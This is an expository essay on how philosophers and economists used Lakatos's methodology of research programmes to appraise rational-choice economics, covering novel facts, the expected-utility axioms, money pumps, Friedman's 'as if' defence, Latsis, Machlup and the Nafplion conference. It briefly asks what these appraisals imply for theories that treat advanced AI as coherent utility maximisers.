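# Lakatosian appraisals of rational-choice economics and what they suggest for theories of coherent AI agents

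## Background: Lakatos's standards and the axioms of rational choice

Rational-choice economics explains behaviour as the best choice available to an agent with consistent preferences, given constraints such as income and prices. In expected utility theory, the part that covers risk, the agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Between 1972 and the early 1990s, some philosophers and economists asked whether such theories were making scientific progress. They took their standards from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science at the London School of Economics, and many of them judged the theories unfavourably.

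Some theories about advanced artificial intelligence start from closely related axioms. Their proponents expect capable systems to behave as coherent maximisers of expected utility, and they derive the systems' likely behaviour from this. The older appraisals of rational-choice theories may therefore bear on these newer ones. If economists worked with the axioms for decades and produced few surprising predictions, that might be a reason to trust the AI theories less. But the problem may have been specific to human beings, or the fault may have been in Lakatos's standards, and in either case the economists' record would not count against the AI theories.

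Appraising rational-choice economics by Lakatos's standards requires knowing exactly what those standards were and what the axioms claim, and people state both loosely. Hands (1993), in *Popper and Lakatos in Economic Methodology*, complained that many economists who borrowed Lakatos's vocabulary used it carelessly, so that their "novel facts" in particular bore little resemblance to his.

### Research programmes

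Lakatos joined Karl Popper's department in 1960, and his method began as a repair to Popper's. Popper wanted scientists to make bold conjectures, test them severely and give up the ones that fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos objected that following this rule would mean rejecting much excellent science. His favourite example was Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, shifts in a way that Newton's mechanics can explain only if another sizable body is pulling on the planet, and there seemed to be no such body. Astronomers knew this for decades and kept Newton's theory anyway. Copernicus's followers had been in a worse position. If the earth moves round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year against the more distant ones, but nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries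 after Copernicus published. Lakatos thought the astronomers were right to keep their theories in both cases.

Scientists can keep a theory after a failed prediction without contradicting themselves. A theory T predicts an observation e only with the help of auxiliary assumptions A, such as the positions and masses of the planets or the workings of the telescope. If T and A together imply e, and e turns out false, then T and A cannot both be true, but the failed prediction does not show which is false. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem. Hands thought it especially severe in economics, where a test relies on many simplifying assumptions and economists can always dispute whether what they observed was "really" involuntary unemployment.

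Lakatos gave his full answer in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), where he appraised research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions, which researchers in the programme agree not to give up when evidence goes against them. The hard core of Newton's programme is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and researchers change the belt so that they can keep the core. The negative heuristic is the rule that they direct every refutation at the belt, not the core. The positive heuristic is the programme's guidance on which problems to take up and how to change the belt. For example, when a planet strays from its computed orbit, a Newtonian looks for another body whose gravity might be disturbing it.

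Hands gives the example of Roy Weintraub's reconstruction, which applies this scheme to general equilibrium theory, the study of how all markets in an economy interact. The hard core includes the propositions that agents have preferences over outcomes, act independently, and optimise subject to constraints. The positive heuristic is to build theories in which agents optimise, and the negative heuristic is to avoid theories involving disequilibrium. Nearly all of applied microeconomics is in the protective belt. An economist who finds a fact about a market that doesn't fit the theory will therefore revise the assumed constraints, or the information buyers had, long before doubting that buyers optimise.

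Popper would have objected to such revisions in themselves, but Lakatos judged them by whether they brought three kinds of progress. A change in the protective belt brings theoretical progress if the new version predicts novel facts, which for now can mean somewhat surprising ones. It brings empirical progress if observation then confirms some of those predictions. It brings heuristic progress if it agrees with the hard core and grows out of the programme's own way of working. A programme is progressive if its changes bring all three, and degenerating if they only absorb anomalies or if its new predictions keep failing.

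Writers in this tradition call a change "ad hoc" when it fails to make one of these kinds of progress, and they number the types of failure. For example, suppose an astronomer wants to defend Newton's theory of gravity even though Mercury's orbit doesn't fit its predictions.

- He might posit an influence that moves Mercury's perihelion by exactly the missing amount and has no other effect on anything. Nobody could test this independently of the fact it was brought in to explain, so the change is ad hoc₁.
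- He might posit an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit and calculate where to point the telescope. This is a proper prediction. If observers look and find nothing, and nothing else that the idea implies checks out either, the change is ad hoc₂.
- He might alter the exponent in the inverse-square law until Mercury comes out right. The altered law has consequences for every other planet, and some of them might even be correct. But he has tampered with the hard core that he set out to protect, and the change is ad hoc₃.

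In economics, for example, suppose a shopper buys less of a good after its price falls, and an economist concludes that the shopper's tastes changed that week. This explanation is ad hoc₁ unless the supposed change of taste shows up in some other purchase, and economists can always resort to it.

### Why the comparison is with rivals

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. He argued that even if Mercury's perihelion refuted Newton's theory of gravitation, scientists rejected it only because of Einstein's theory. Until then, the refutation raised the tension in physics and showed that something needed revising, but not what.

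Part of his reason is that an experiment never tests a single theory against bare facts. He imagined astronomers testing a theory of gravity on the satellites of a distant radio star. They cannot see the satellites, so they compute the positions from radio signals, using a theory of radio optics. If the positions disagree with the theory of gravity, the two theories conflict, and the astronomers may replace either one. Choosing well requires comparing what each replacement would bring.

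The essay that Lakatos and Musgrave published uses Mercury to illustrate the steps that a strict falsificationist would have to follow. At first, the failed prediction counts against three things together: Newton's theory, the initial conditions, and a *ceteris paribus* clause, the assumption that nothing else is acting on the planet. The astronomer tests the initial conditions and decides to trust them. He then tests the clause by naming possible disturbing influences and checking for each. If he keeps finding none, he may decide to trust the clause as well, and only then is Mercury a refutation of Newton rather than an anomaly. Lakatos called this last decision very risky, because the next influence on the list might have explained the failed prediction.

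Another, simpler reason to compare programmes is that, in Lakatos's view, every theory always has unsolved anomalies, so their existence cannot distinguish good programmes from bad ones. A more useful test is to compare a programme's predictions with those its competitors have made about the same phenomena. It is less clear whether Lakatos thought scientists should keep a hopeless programme until a better one arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this by pointing to his treatment of Marxism, which he seemed willing to see people abandon with no successor in view.

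A Lakatosian verdict that a research programme is degenerating describes its standing at the time and may later be reversed. In 1974 the philosopher Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating in comparison with the programme that explained them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn reported massive gains in IQ from one generation to the next. Because the groups being compared were parents or grandparents and their own descendants, heredity could not explain the difference, and the environmental programme moved ahead. Lakatos's method allows for such reversals, so the episode does not refute it.

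Lakatos also insisted that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists. Scientists could keep working on a degenerating programme if they admitted how poor its record was. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that standards under which no one ever has to stop are hardly different from no standards, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found no worked-out reply in Lakatos's surviving letters. Lakatos also took truth to be the aim of science, but nothing in his rules shows that progressive programmes are closer to it. He told Popper that an extra principle, a "whiff of 'inductivism'", was needed to connect a theory's success in tests with its nearness to truth, and his own method needs the same principle. A poor record of prediction therefore does not by itself prove that a programme's hard core is false, including in economics.

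### What counts as a novel fact

This scheme depends on the meaning of "novel", which Lakatos did not define consistently. In 1970 he called a fact novel if it was "hitherto unexpected", a demanding standard that required the fact to be unknown and unlikely given what people already believed. A prediction from Einstein's theory meets this standard easily. The theory implied that two stars would appear a different distance apart when seen close to the sun during an eclipse than when seen at night, and nobody had thought of measuring this before.

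Taken strictly, this sense gives a theory no credit for explaining a known fact. Newton's theory would get none for deriving Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because astronomers already knew them. Lakatos therefore added that a known fact could count as novel if a theory explained it in a new way. As Carrier recounts in *On Novel Facts* (1988), the philosopher Elie Zahar objected in 1973 that any new theory changes the connections between its concepts and the world, and so explains nearly everything it covers in a new way. Almost every theory would then meet the standard, which would make it useless.

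Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it did not belong to the problem situation that governed the hypothesis's construction. In 1978 John Worrall put the same idea more simply: "one can't use the same fact twice", once to build a theory and again to support it. For example, if a researcher estimates a person's utility function from fifty choices, the function's fit to those choices is accommodation and provides no support. The researcher can test the function by checking whether it predicts a fifty-first choice.

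Alan Musgrave objected to this in 1974, noting that if two scientists arrived at the same theory by different routes, the same evidence would support one of them and not the other. Carrier pressed the point with the history of chemistry. Historians disagree about what led Antoine Lavoisier to his oxygen theory of combustion, and until they settled the question, chemists would not know which evidence supports the theory. If he began with the release of gas when metals are recovered from their calces (the powders that metals turn into on strong heating), that release cannot support the theory. If he began with the puzzle of why metals gain weight when heated, the release of gas supports the theory and the gain in weight does not.

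In 1982 Michael Gardner suggested that a fact is novel if the theorist personally did not know it. This criterion is simpler but no better. It depends on the theorist's own word, and if two people propose the same hypothesis on the same evidence, it gives more credit to the one who knew less. Worrall tried to avoid relying on the theorist's biography at all by asking whether the programme's heuristic gives independent reasons for the hypothesis, or whether the theorist had to derive it from the results. This test works well where a theorist sets a free parameter from data, but Carrier thought it had not been made precise for much else.

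Another approach disregards the theorist and counts a fact as novel if the rival theory gave no reason to expect it. Carrier's own criterion, which takes this approach, says that a hypothesis explains a fact acceptably if it also explains at least one other, independent fact that either contradicts the rival theory or falls outside its scope. He defines a fact as a lawful relation between two measurable quantities, so repeating an experiment more precisely does not produce a second fact.

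The shift in Mercury's perihelion shows how much the choice matters. Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, yields the observed shift without a hidden planet.

| Sense of "novel fact" | Is Mercury's perihelion novel for general relativity? |
|---|---|
| Unknown when the theorist proposed the theory | No. Astronomers had known of the shift for decades. |
| Not used in building the theory (Zahar, Worrall) | Yes, if Einstein was working on other problems and the result came as a by-product. |
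| Not expected on the rival theory | Yes. Newton's theory gave no reason to expect it without a further body, and nobody found one. |

The verdict in the middle row is conditional because it rests on a claim about Einstein's working history. Zahar regarded the Mercury result as an unexpected success for Einstein's programme, and Lakatos accepted his amendment in a paper they wrote together. But papers showing that Einstein had checked drafts of the theory against Mercury would put the verdict in doubt. The verdict in the last row is safer because it depends only on the two theories. Carrier's version also requires a second, independent success that Newton's theory cannot match, and the eclipse measurements are the natural candidate.

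Whether work in economics counts as progress depends largely on which sense of "novelty" is used. Hands observed that economists often seek new explanations of well-known facts, or explanations of known facts from fewer assumptions. If novelty means "unknown at the time", none of that work can count as progress. He also concluded that predictions of novel facts were rare in the case studies that used Lakatos's terms faithfully. He still thought some of the historical work valuable, including a 1972 paper by Lakatos's disciple Spiro Latsis.

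### Four axioms and a theorem

The axioms that matter most here come from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and concern preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A to B, and pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms are as follows.

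- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent prefers one or is indifferent, and never simply lacks a view.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.
- Independence: for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

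The expected-utility formula depends mainly on the independence axiom. By this axiom, someone who prefers an apple to a pear should also prefer "apple on heads, nothing on tails" to "pear on heads, nothing on tails", because the two gambles differ only in what happens on heads. Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the axiom explicitly. Later writers stated it in the early 1950s, while the French economist Maurice Allais was devising the pair of choices in which many people violate it.

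Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with the question of whether anyone would accept some chance of death for $10. Many people say no, but the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Completeness is harder to judge, because it depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just whatever the agent chooses, completeness holds automatically, since the agent will do something. The axiom is doubtful if a preference is a considered judgement, because a reasonable person may be unable to say whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness, and most decision theorists require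 only that the agent could fill in the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules. Hands listed completeness in consumer theory among the assumptions that are falsifiable in logic but not in practice, and such assumptions fit easily in a hard core.

Now the theorem. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

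EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

where o₁ to oₖ are the outcomes of lottery L and p₁ to pₖ are their probabilities. The function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so if u works then a·u + b works equally well for any positive a and any b. Temperature scales have the same freedom.

Utilities can be found by comparing a sure outcome with lotteries. Suppose someone choosing a holiday ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then vary the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between those two until the person finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. Starting from 1 and 5 instead of 0 and 1 would give 4 for Bangkok. Both scales describe the same preferences, since the second is four times the first plus one.

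The theorem shows only that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, then a utility function u represents them. Whether any person, firm or machine obeys the axioms is a separate question that no proof can settle. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, since u describes a pattern in its preferences and need not exist anywhere inside it. The theorem also doesn't restrict what the agent cares about, so an agent that ranks holidays by the number of letters in the city's name can satisfy all four axioms. A single choice between two different options therefore never contradicts the theory, because some u will always fit it. The axioms start to exclude things only when an observer has several choices to compare and assumes that the preferences and the options stayed the same between them.

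The utility numbers also may not measure how strongly the agent wants things. In the example, Bangkok's utility exceeds Amsterdam's by ¾, and Cardiff's exceeds Bangkok's by ¼. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory treats such numbers as conveying relative strength of preference, which would mean that the first improvement matters three times as much to the traveller as the second. Mongin reports that the long debate of the 1950s went mostly against this reading. The numbers come from choices between gambles and may reflect the traveller's attitude to risk, and reading them as intensities requires additional axioms that the theorem does not include. The economist John Harsanyi disagreed and built a theory of welfare on reading them as intensities. On either view, the numbers cannot be used to compare one person's utility with another's.

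The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, like those of dice. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a related result for cases where they are not given. From a longer list of axioms about preferences, he derived both a utility function and a probability function that represents the agent's beliefs.

### A money pump

The best-known argument for obeying the transitivity axiom is the money pump, in which an agent with intransitive preferences accepts each trade in a series that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

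Suppose car B is faster than car A, car C is safer than car B, and car A is more beautiful than car C. An owner who attends to whatever stands out in each comparison might prefer B to A for speed, C to B for safety, and A to C for looks, so the preferences run in a circle. Suppose also that the owner starts with car A and $100 and would pay $1 for each move to a preferred car, and that a dealer knows this.

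| Trade | Owner gives | Owner gets | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Car A | $100 |
| 1 | Car A and $1 | Car B | $99 |
| 2 | Car B and $1 | Car C | $98 |
| 3 | Car C and $1 | Car A | $97 |

The owner saw every trade as an improvement but ends up with the original car and $3 less. After thirty-three rounds the owner has car A and $1. No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would need u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), which together make u(A) greater than itself.

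The argument requires more than cyclic preferences. The owner must consider each offer separately, because an owner who foresees the whole sequence may turn down the first trade or stop after the second. A dealer must also have the right cars and know the owner's preferences. Even then, the argument applies only to cyclic preferences. An owner who neither prefers one of A and B nor is indifferent between them, and so keeps whichever car is in the garage, violates completeness, but this dealer cannot exploit that. Supporters of independence rely mainly on a different argument, that an agent's choice at a later branch of a decision tree should be consistent with the plan it made at the start. Writers on AI have since used similar reasoning in coherence arguments, and how much that reasoning supports depends on which of the conditions hold for the system in question.

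Philosophers have also disputed whether the car owner is making a mistake. Larry Temkin, among others, sees no reason for transitivity to hold when different features matter in different comparisons. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how the owner sees a car, a full description of the option should include that. "B when the alternative is A" is then a different option from "B when the alternative is C", and the circle disappears. Broome may well be right about rationality, but when his reply is used to defend a theory of behaviour, it looks very much like a change to the protective belt, and it can remove any observed circle. Lakatos would ask whether the redescription predicts anything else.

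### Describing, prescribing and "as if"

That difference between a point about rationality and a theory of behaviour recurs throughout the subject, because people use the same axioms to make quite different claims.

On the descriptive reading, which economists call positive, expected utility theory is a claim about how people choose, so experiments bear on it directly. If most subjects systematically violate the independence axiom, the theory has an anomaly, and its defenders must blame some auxiliary assumption, such as the subjects' grasp of probability or the size of the rewards. On the normative reading, the theory sets out how a rational agent ought to choose, so a violation counts against the subject rather than the theory, at least at first. But normative theorists become uneasy when thoughtful people understand their own violation and stand by it, as many do with Allais's choices.

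The "as if" reading claims less than the descriptive one. People need not have utilities in their heads or calculate with them, as long as they behave as if they did, and the test of the theory is whether it predicts behaviour correctly. This is in the spirit of Milton Friedman's writings on method, and Mongin finds a similar defence of expected utility already in Friedman's articles with Savage. On this reading, psychological evidence can neither support nor undermine the theory. Evidence about choices still can, since a person whose choices violate the independence axiom is not behaving as if maximising expected utility.

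In practice, people often mix these readings. Mongin points out that any of the axioms can be interpreted as positive or normative, and that experimenters sometimes ask subjects whether they accept the principle they have just violated. Advisers who apply the theory in business or medicine have to estimate a client's utilities from the client's own answers, which assumes that the client already obeys some theory of choice. They then use the estimates to recommend what the client should do. Defenders of the axioms may also be tempted to present them as a description while they fit the data, and to say they were only ever a norm when they no longer fit.

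Lakatos's tests of theoretical and empirical progress suit the descriptive and "as if" readings, which make predictions. A purely normative theory predicts no facts, so it would be unfair to fault it for failing those tests. But Lakatos once appraised a programme that made no predictions, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. Lakatos judged in 1968 that the programme had drifted, through a long chain of sub-problems, into technical work on drawing coloured balls from an urn. Some of the sub-problems had solutions, which made the programme look active, but Lakatos asked whether the problems it ended up solving were at least as interesting as the one it began with. A normative theory of rational agents can degenerate in the same way, even if all its theorems are correct.

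## The first appraisals: Latsis and Blaug, 1972–1980

Economists liked the "as if" reading partly because it helped them defend the textbook theory of the firm. In that theory, a company picks the price and output that bring the highest profit, which means expanding until one more unit would add as much to costs as to revenue. Researchers at Oxford attacked the theory in 1939, and in 1946 the American economist Richard Lester attacked its account of hiring. Fritz Machlup, an Austrian-born economist, defended it against Lester. In *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup (1967) recalled that the critics thought they could refute the theory by showing that real managers found its calculations difficult or impossible.

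Milton Friedman gave the best-known answer in a 1953 essay, which Hausman (2007) reprints in *The Philosophy of Economics* and calls the twentieth century's most influential work on economic methodology. Friedman held that economists should test a theory only by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. An expert billiards player shoots as if he had solved the equations for the paths of the balls, and the equations may predict his shots very well even if he knows no mathematics. In Friedman's view, firms may likewise behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves.

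Some of Friedman's view is close to what Lakatos wrote later. Friedman allowed that a prediction could concern a past event, such as one in 1906, provided the person making it did not already know about the event. This resembles Gardner's sense of a novel fact. Friedman also thought that economists should reject a hypothesis if its predictions fail more often than those of an alternative. But he did not require each new version of a theory to predict something new, and he mentioned "fruitfulness" mainly as a way to choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. A theory that only repeats each year that a tax on petrol will raise the price of petrol can keep passing Friedman's test, but it is not progressive by Lakatos's standards because it predicts nothing new.

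### Survival in place of calculation

Friedman also gave a reason to expect firms to behave "as if" they maximised profit. Managers may choose their methods by habit, by hunch or by copying a neighbour, but firms whose methods happen to come close to maximising profit will prosper, and the others will tend to go out of business. The surviving firms will look like maximisers.

Armen Alchian had published a more cautious argument of this sort in 1950. He imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of the roads. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where cars will still be moving later, even though no driver chose that road for its petrol. Alchian stressed that firms need only a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one.

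Suppose that a baker who makes q thousand cakes a month has costs of 9 + q² thousand pounds. The lowest cost he can reach is £6 a cake, and he reaches it only by making exactly 3,000. If many bakers sell identical cakes and anyone can open a bakery, competition pushes the price down to £6. His monthly profit in thousands of pounds is then

6q − (9 + q²) = −(q − 3)²

so he breaks even at 3,000 cakes and loses money at any other output. If he is still in business after some years, he must be maximising, whether he does it by calculus or by superstition.

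If the baker instead has an isolated town to himself, he can sell q thousand cakes a month at 24 − 3q pounds each. His profit is highest, at £27,000 a month, when he makes 3,000 cakes and charges £15 each. But he covers his costs at any output between about 400 and 5,600 cakes, so without competitors he can choose badly for years and stay in business. Someone might buy him out and run the bakery better, but the buyer would have to know more about the business than he does.

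Even in the competitive market, somebody has to find the right output before selection can favour it. If every baker makes 4,000 cakes at a cost of £6.25 each, the price settles at £6.25 and they all survive until one of them tries making 3,000. Bakers' habits and costs must also stay the same for long enough, or bankruptcy will remove bakers whose methods would have suited the next year. Selection therefore supports the assumption of maximising behaviour only under particular conditions, and similar questions arise when writers on AI appeal to selection by training.

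### Situational determinism

Latsis's *Situational determinism in economics* (1972) applied Lakatos's test to Friedman's kind of defence. In *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006*, Mäki credits Latsis as the first to show how Lakatos's scheme applies to an economic theory.

The competitive baker's circumstances leave him only one course of action. Latsis called this a single-exit situation. When a cinema with one door catches fire, an observer can predict where the audience will run without knowing anything about the people in it. Latsis called explaining behaviour by the agent's situation alone "situational determinism". Mäki says that behaviour then becomes reaction instead of action. In a multiple-exit situation, an observer also has to know something about the agent, such as how it gets information and reaches decisions.

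A baker with no competitors in town can choose among many levels of output. Textbook theory singles out one by assuming that he wants the highest profit and knows how to get it. Cases like this expose a weakness in combining the "as if" defence with the selection argument. Selection best supports the assumption that firms maximise profit when competition leaves them only one viable option, but then their situation already largely determines what they do. When firms have many options, economists need the assumption to make any prediction at all, and selection supports it much less.

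According to Mäki, Latsis put profit maximisation, perfect information and independent decisions by firms in the programme's hard core, and assumptions about the product in its protective belt. The positive heuristic is to find the conditions for equilibrium and then use comparative statics to work out how the equilibrium moves when something changes, such as a tax or a wage.

Latsis then looked at what happened when economists revised the belt. In perfect competition all sellers offer the same product. Edward Chamberlin's theory of monopolistic competition, published in 1933, has many sellers whose products differ slightly, so each keeps some customers even if he charges more than his neighbours. Suppose rivals with their own specialities move into the isolated town and take customers from our baker until he can charge only 12 − 3q pounds a cake. His profit is now −(2q − 3)². He breaks even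 at 1,500 cakes, sold at £7.50 each, and loses money at any other output, so the new model, though more realistic about the product, again leaves him with a single exit.

Latsis concluded that this revision brought no theoretical progress, since it predicted no novel facts. As Mäki reports it, the reason is that the model yields no such predictions without input data that economists did not have. In the bakery example, these data would include how readily customers switch from one baker's cakes to another's. If the town grows and new bakers arrive until nobody makes a profit, the price returns to £6 in perfect competition, but in monopolistic competition it depends on this switching, which determines how far a baker must cut his price to sell more.

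| Price cut needed to sell another 1,000 cakes | Price at which the baker breaks even | His monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| None (perfect competition) | £6.00 | 3,000 |
| £1.25 | £6.50 | 2,000 |
| £3.00 | £7.50 | 1,500 |
| £8.00 | £10.00 | 1,000 |

If the newcomers copy the existing cakes, customers switch more easily and the price may fall from £7.50 to £6.50. If the newcomers specialise and customers become attached to a favourite, the price may rise to £10. Chamberlin's model is compatible with both outcomes, so an economist who doesn't know how customers will respond cannot even predict whether the price will rise or fall.

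The two models do make different predictions about output. In every row but the first, the bakers produce less than the output at which cakes are cheapest to make, which perfect competition rules out. But economists already knew of such firms. Piero Sraffa had observed in 1926 that manufacturers usually stop expanding because it is difficult to sell more without cutting the price, and he thought rising production costs mattered much less. The prediction is therefore novel only in the weaker senses.

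Latsis favoured a rival programme, which he called economic behaviouralism. Its leading figure, Herbert Simon, argued that people lack the information and computing power to maximise, so they search until they find an option that is good enough. He called this satisficing. Richard Cyert and James March applied this idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). As Machlup summarised their theory, a company is a coalition whose members bargain over five goals, for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. The members never fully resolve their conflicts, and they adjust the goals in response to the company's results. An economist who wants to predict such a company's prices has to study from the inside how it makes decisions. Cyert and March did this in a department store and wrote a computer program that followed the staff's rules of thumb. The program reproduced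 most of the prices in their test to the penny.

Latsis did not tell economists to switch from situational determinism to behaviouralism. He granted that situational determinism could still help develop mathematical techniques and answer some questions that behaviouralism could not. The behavioural programme was also young, and Mäki finds it understandable that Latsis left the final judgement open.

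### Machlup's defence

Machlup replied in the same journal in 1974, under the same title. He had little reason to object to the label, since he had long described price theory in much the same way. Langlois (1985), in *From the Knowledge of Economics to the Economics of Knowledge*, traces this view to Vienna in the 1920s, where Machlup studied with Ludwig von Mises. Mises wanted economics to have exact laws, but he also believed in free will. As a compromise, he left people free to choose their ends and studied only what their situation then required of them.

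As early as 1936, Machlup explained when economists can predict an outcome without knowing the people involved. They can predict that a very large harvest will lower the price of wheat, because no single farmer can affect the price. But no general law predicts whether a central bank will lend to commercial banks that are close to failing, because that depends on the particular people who run the central bank.

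He gave a fuller defence in *Theories of the Firm*, where he distinguished four questions about cotton textiles:

- What will their prices be?
- What will the X Corporation charge?
- How will a rise in wages affect the prices of cotton textiles?
- How will the X Corporation change its prices when wages rise?

Machlup argued that price theory can answer only the question about wages and textile prices in general. It may suggest how the X Corporation will respond, but that answer could easily be wrong. The firm in the theory is a "theoretical link" between the rise in wages and the rise in prices, not a description of a real company such as General Motors. Lester's managers therefore could not refute the theory by describing how they made decisions.

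Machlup listed a dozen reasons why real managers might not maximise profit, including leisure, prestige, office politics and a bad conscience, and he accepted that each might be real in some circumstances. But he doubted that they would often reverse the direction of a competitive industry's response to a change. If the government raises the duty on foreign cloth, domestic managers may give up some of the extra profit for golf and cocktail parties, but Machlup thought it unlikely that they would relax so much that total output fell. He agreed that the simple profit-maximising model works much less well when there are few sellers, because the character of each one then matters.

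This is a strong reply to the complaint that the assumptions are unrealistic, but it greatly narrows the theory's scope. Langlois remarked that Machlup's version of the theory excludes nearly all of the neoclassical programme as economists pursued it in the 1980s. The reply also fails to answer Latsis's complaint about novelty, because economists had long known that higher wages raise prices and that higher duties encourage domestic producers.

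Machlup did not judge theories by their novel predictions, so showing that price theory predicts few new facts does not refute his position. Latsis had classed him as a conventionalist, someone who treats a theory's basic propositions as conventions for organising an analysis, which make no assertions about the world. Machlup accepted the label in 1978. As Langlois explains, Machlup's final criterion is the relief and satisfied curiosity that researchers feel when they see how observed regularities fit into a coherent system. But researchers can get the same feeling from a bad theory, so that feeling is a poor guide to choosing between Machlup's account of firms and Simon's.

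### The comparison Latsis did not make

Lakatos's method requires comparing rival programmes, but Mäki points out that Latsis described two and measured the progress of only one. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, credits Latsis with showing how strongly economists are drawn to fully deterministic models, but agrees with critics that his grounds for the alternative were incompatible with Lakatos's method. More realistic psychology counts as progress in Lakatos's sense only if it leads to novel facts.

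Latsis could have started with Cyert and March's computer program for a department store, which made many precise predictions of the kind that Machlup said price theory could not make. But the predictions all came from rules that the researchers had learned by studying that store, and by Carrier's definition, hundreds of prices that follow from one mark-up rule would count as a single fact. The behavioural programme might still have come out ahead, but Latsis would have had to argue for that, and make a similar argument for each of the programme's other successes.

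Both programmes have since done better than a reader of Latsis in 1972 might have guessed. Behavioural economics grew into a large field, though Mäki thinks this happened independently of Latsis's Lakatosian arguments. Monopolistic competition also revived. In 1977 Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz replaced the missing data with the assumption that all consumers have the same taste for variety and a constant readiness to substitute one product for another. Paul Krugman combined this with increasing returns, which make it cheaper to produce each variety in one place, to explain why similar rich countries sell each other cars. The older theory of trade, which relied on differences between countries, gave little reason to expect this.

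Economists already knew that similar countries trade similar goods, so Krugman's explanation counts as novel only if novelty means that the rival theory gave no reason to expect the fact. But his 1980 version also had a less familiar implication, that a country tends to export the goods for which it has an unusually large home market. Mäki notes that monopolistic competition has since helped to connect trade theory with urban economics, growth theory and development economics, and suggests that a more generous appraisal may now be fair, though he cautions that economists have not always meant the same thing by "monopolistic competition". Still, the firms in Krugman's models maximise profit just as Chamberlin's do, so a programme that Latsis judged degenerating recovered without giving up that part of its hard core.

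### The Nafplion conference

Lakatos died in February 1974. From 2 to 14 September that year, Latsis organised a conference on research programmes in physics and economics at Nafplion, Greece, which participants remembered as the conference of a lifetime. The economics papers appeared in *Method and appraisal in economics*, edited by Latsis (1976). Economists and philosophers argued in the book's terms for about fifteen years, until a second conference, on Capri in 1989, largely ended the enthusiasm for Lakatos.

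*Method and appraisal in economics* started from Latsis's view that the history of economics held few widely recognised theoretical achievements, and that there was little agreement on the standards by which one theory improves on another. The book includes a chapter by Simon on rationality as a procedure for reaching decisions, and one by Neil De Marchi on the Leontief paradox, an anomaly in trade theory. Wassily Leontief had found in 1953 that American exports used less capital per worker than American goods that competed with imports, although the United States had more capital per worker than its trading partners. Many trade theorists kept the theory and revised its protective belt, for instance by counting skilled labour separately.

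Some contributors had doubts about the whole exercise. Leijonhufvud (1976), in *Schools, 'revolutions' and research programmes in economic theory*, recalled that at their only meeting Lakatos told him to write a paper retelling the story of the Keynesian revolution for non-economists and asking whether it looked more like a revolution in Thomas Kuhn's sense or a shift between research programmes. Leijonhufvud wrote the paper, but he was unsure what economists could learn from a philosophical debate with so few case studies from the social sciences. Lakatos wanted economists to supply those case studies, but until they did, they would be applying standards developed largely from the history of physics and chemistry.

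Hicks (1976) raised a deeper objection in *'Revolutions' in economics*. He agreed that economists could usefully study their revolutions much as historians of science study scientific ones, but thought that revolutions in economics had a very different significance. Working economists use the history of their subject, whereas astronomers have no professional use for Ptolemy, and Hicks compared economics in this respect to art or philosophy. The later return of monopolistic competition fits his description well. If economists regularly revive old theories when circumstances or techniques change, then calling a programme degenerating describes its recent output but gives little indication of whether they will want it again. Lakatos could accept this, since he allowed for comebacks, but it makes his verdicts less useful to an economist deciding what to work on.

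In *The Methodology of Economic Research Programmes*, his 1979 review of the book, Hands complained that most of the contributors had misunderstood falsification as a conflict between theory and hard facts. Popper held, as Lakatos did in his example of the radio star, that observations depend on theories too. Scientists therefore have to decide which statements to treat as observations, and a test is relative to that decision. Hands found the mistake among both Popper's admirers and his critics in the volume. He also noted that Latsis had contrasted falsificationism with conventionalism without mentioning that Popper's falsificationism contains a conventional element.

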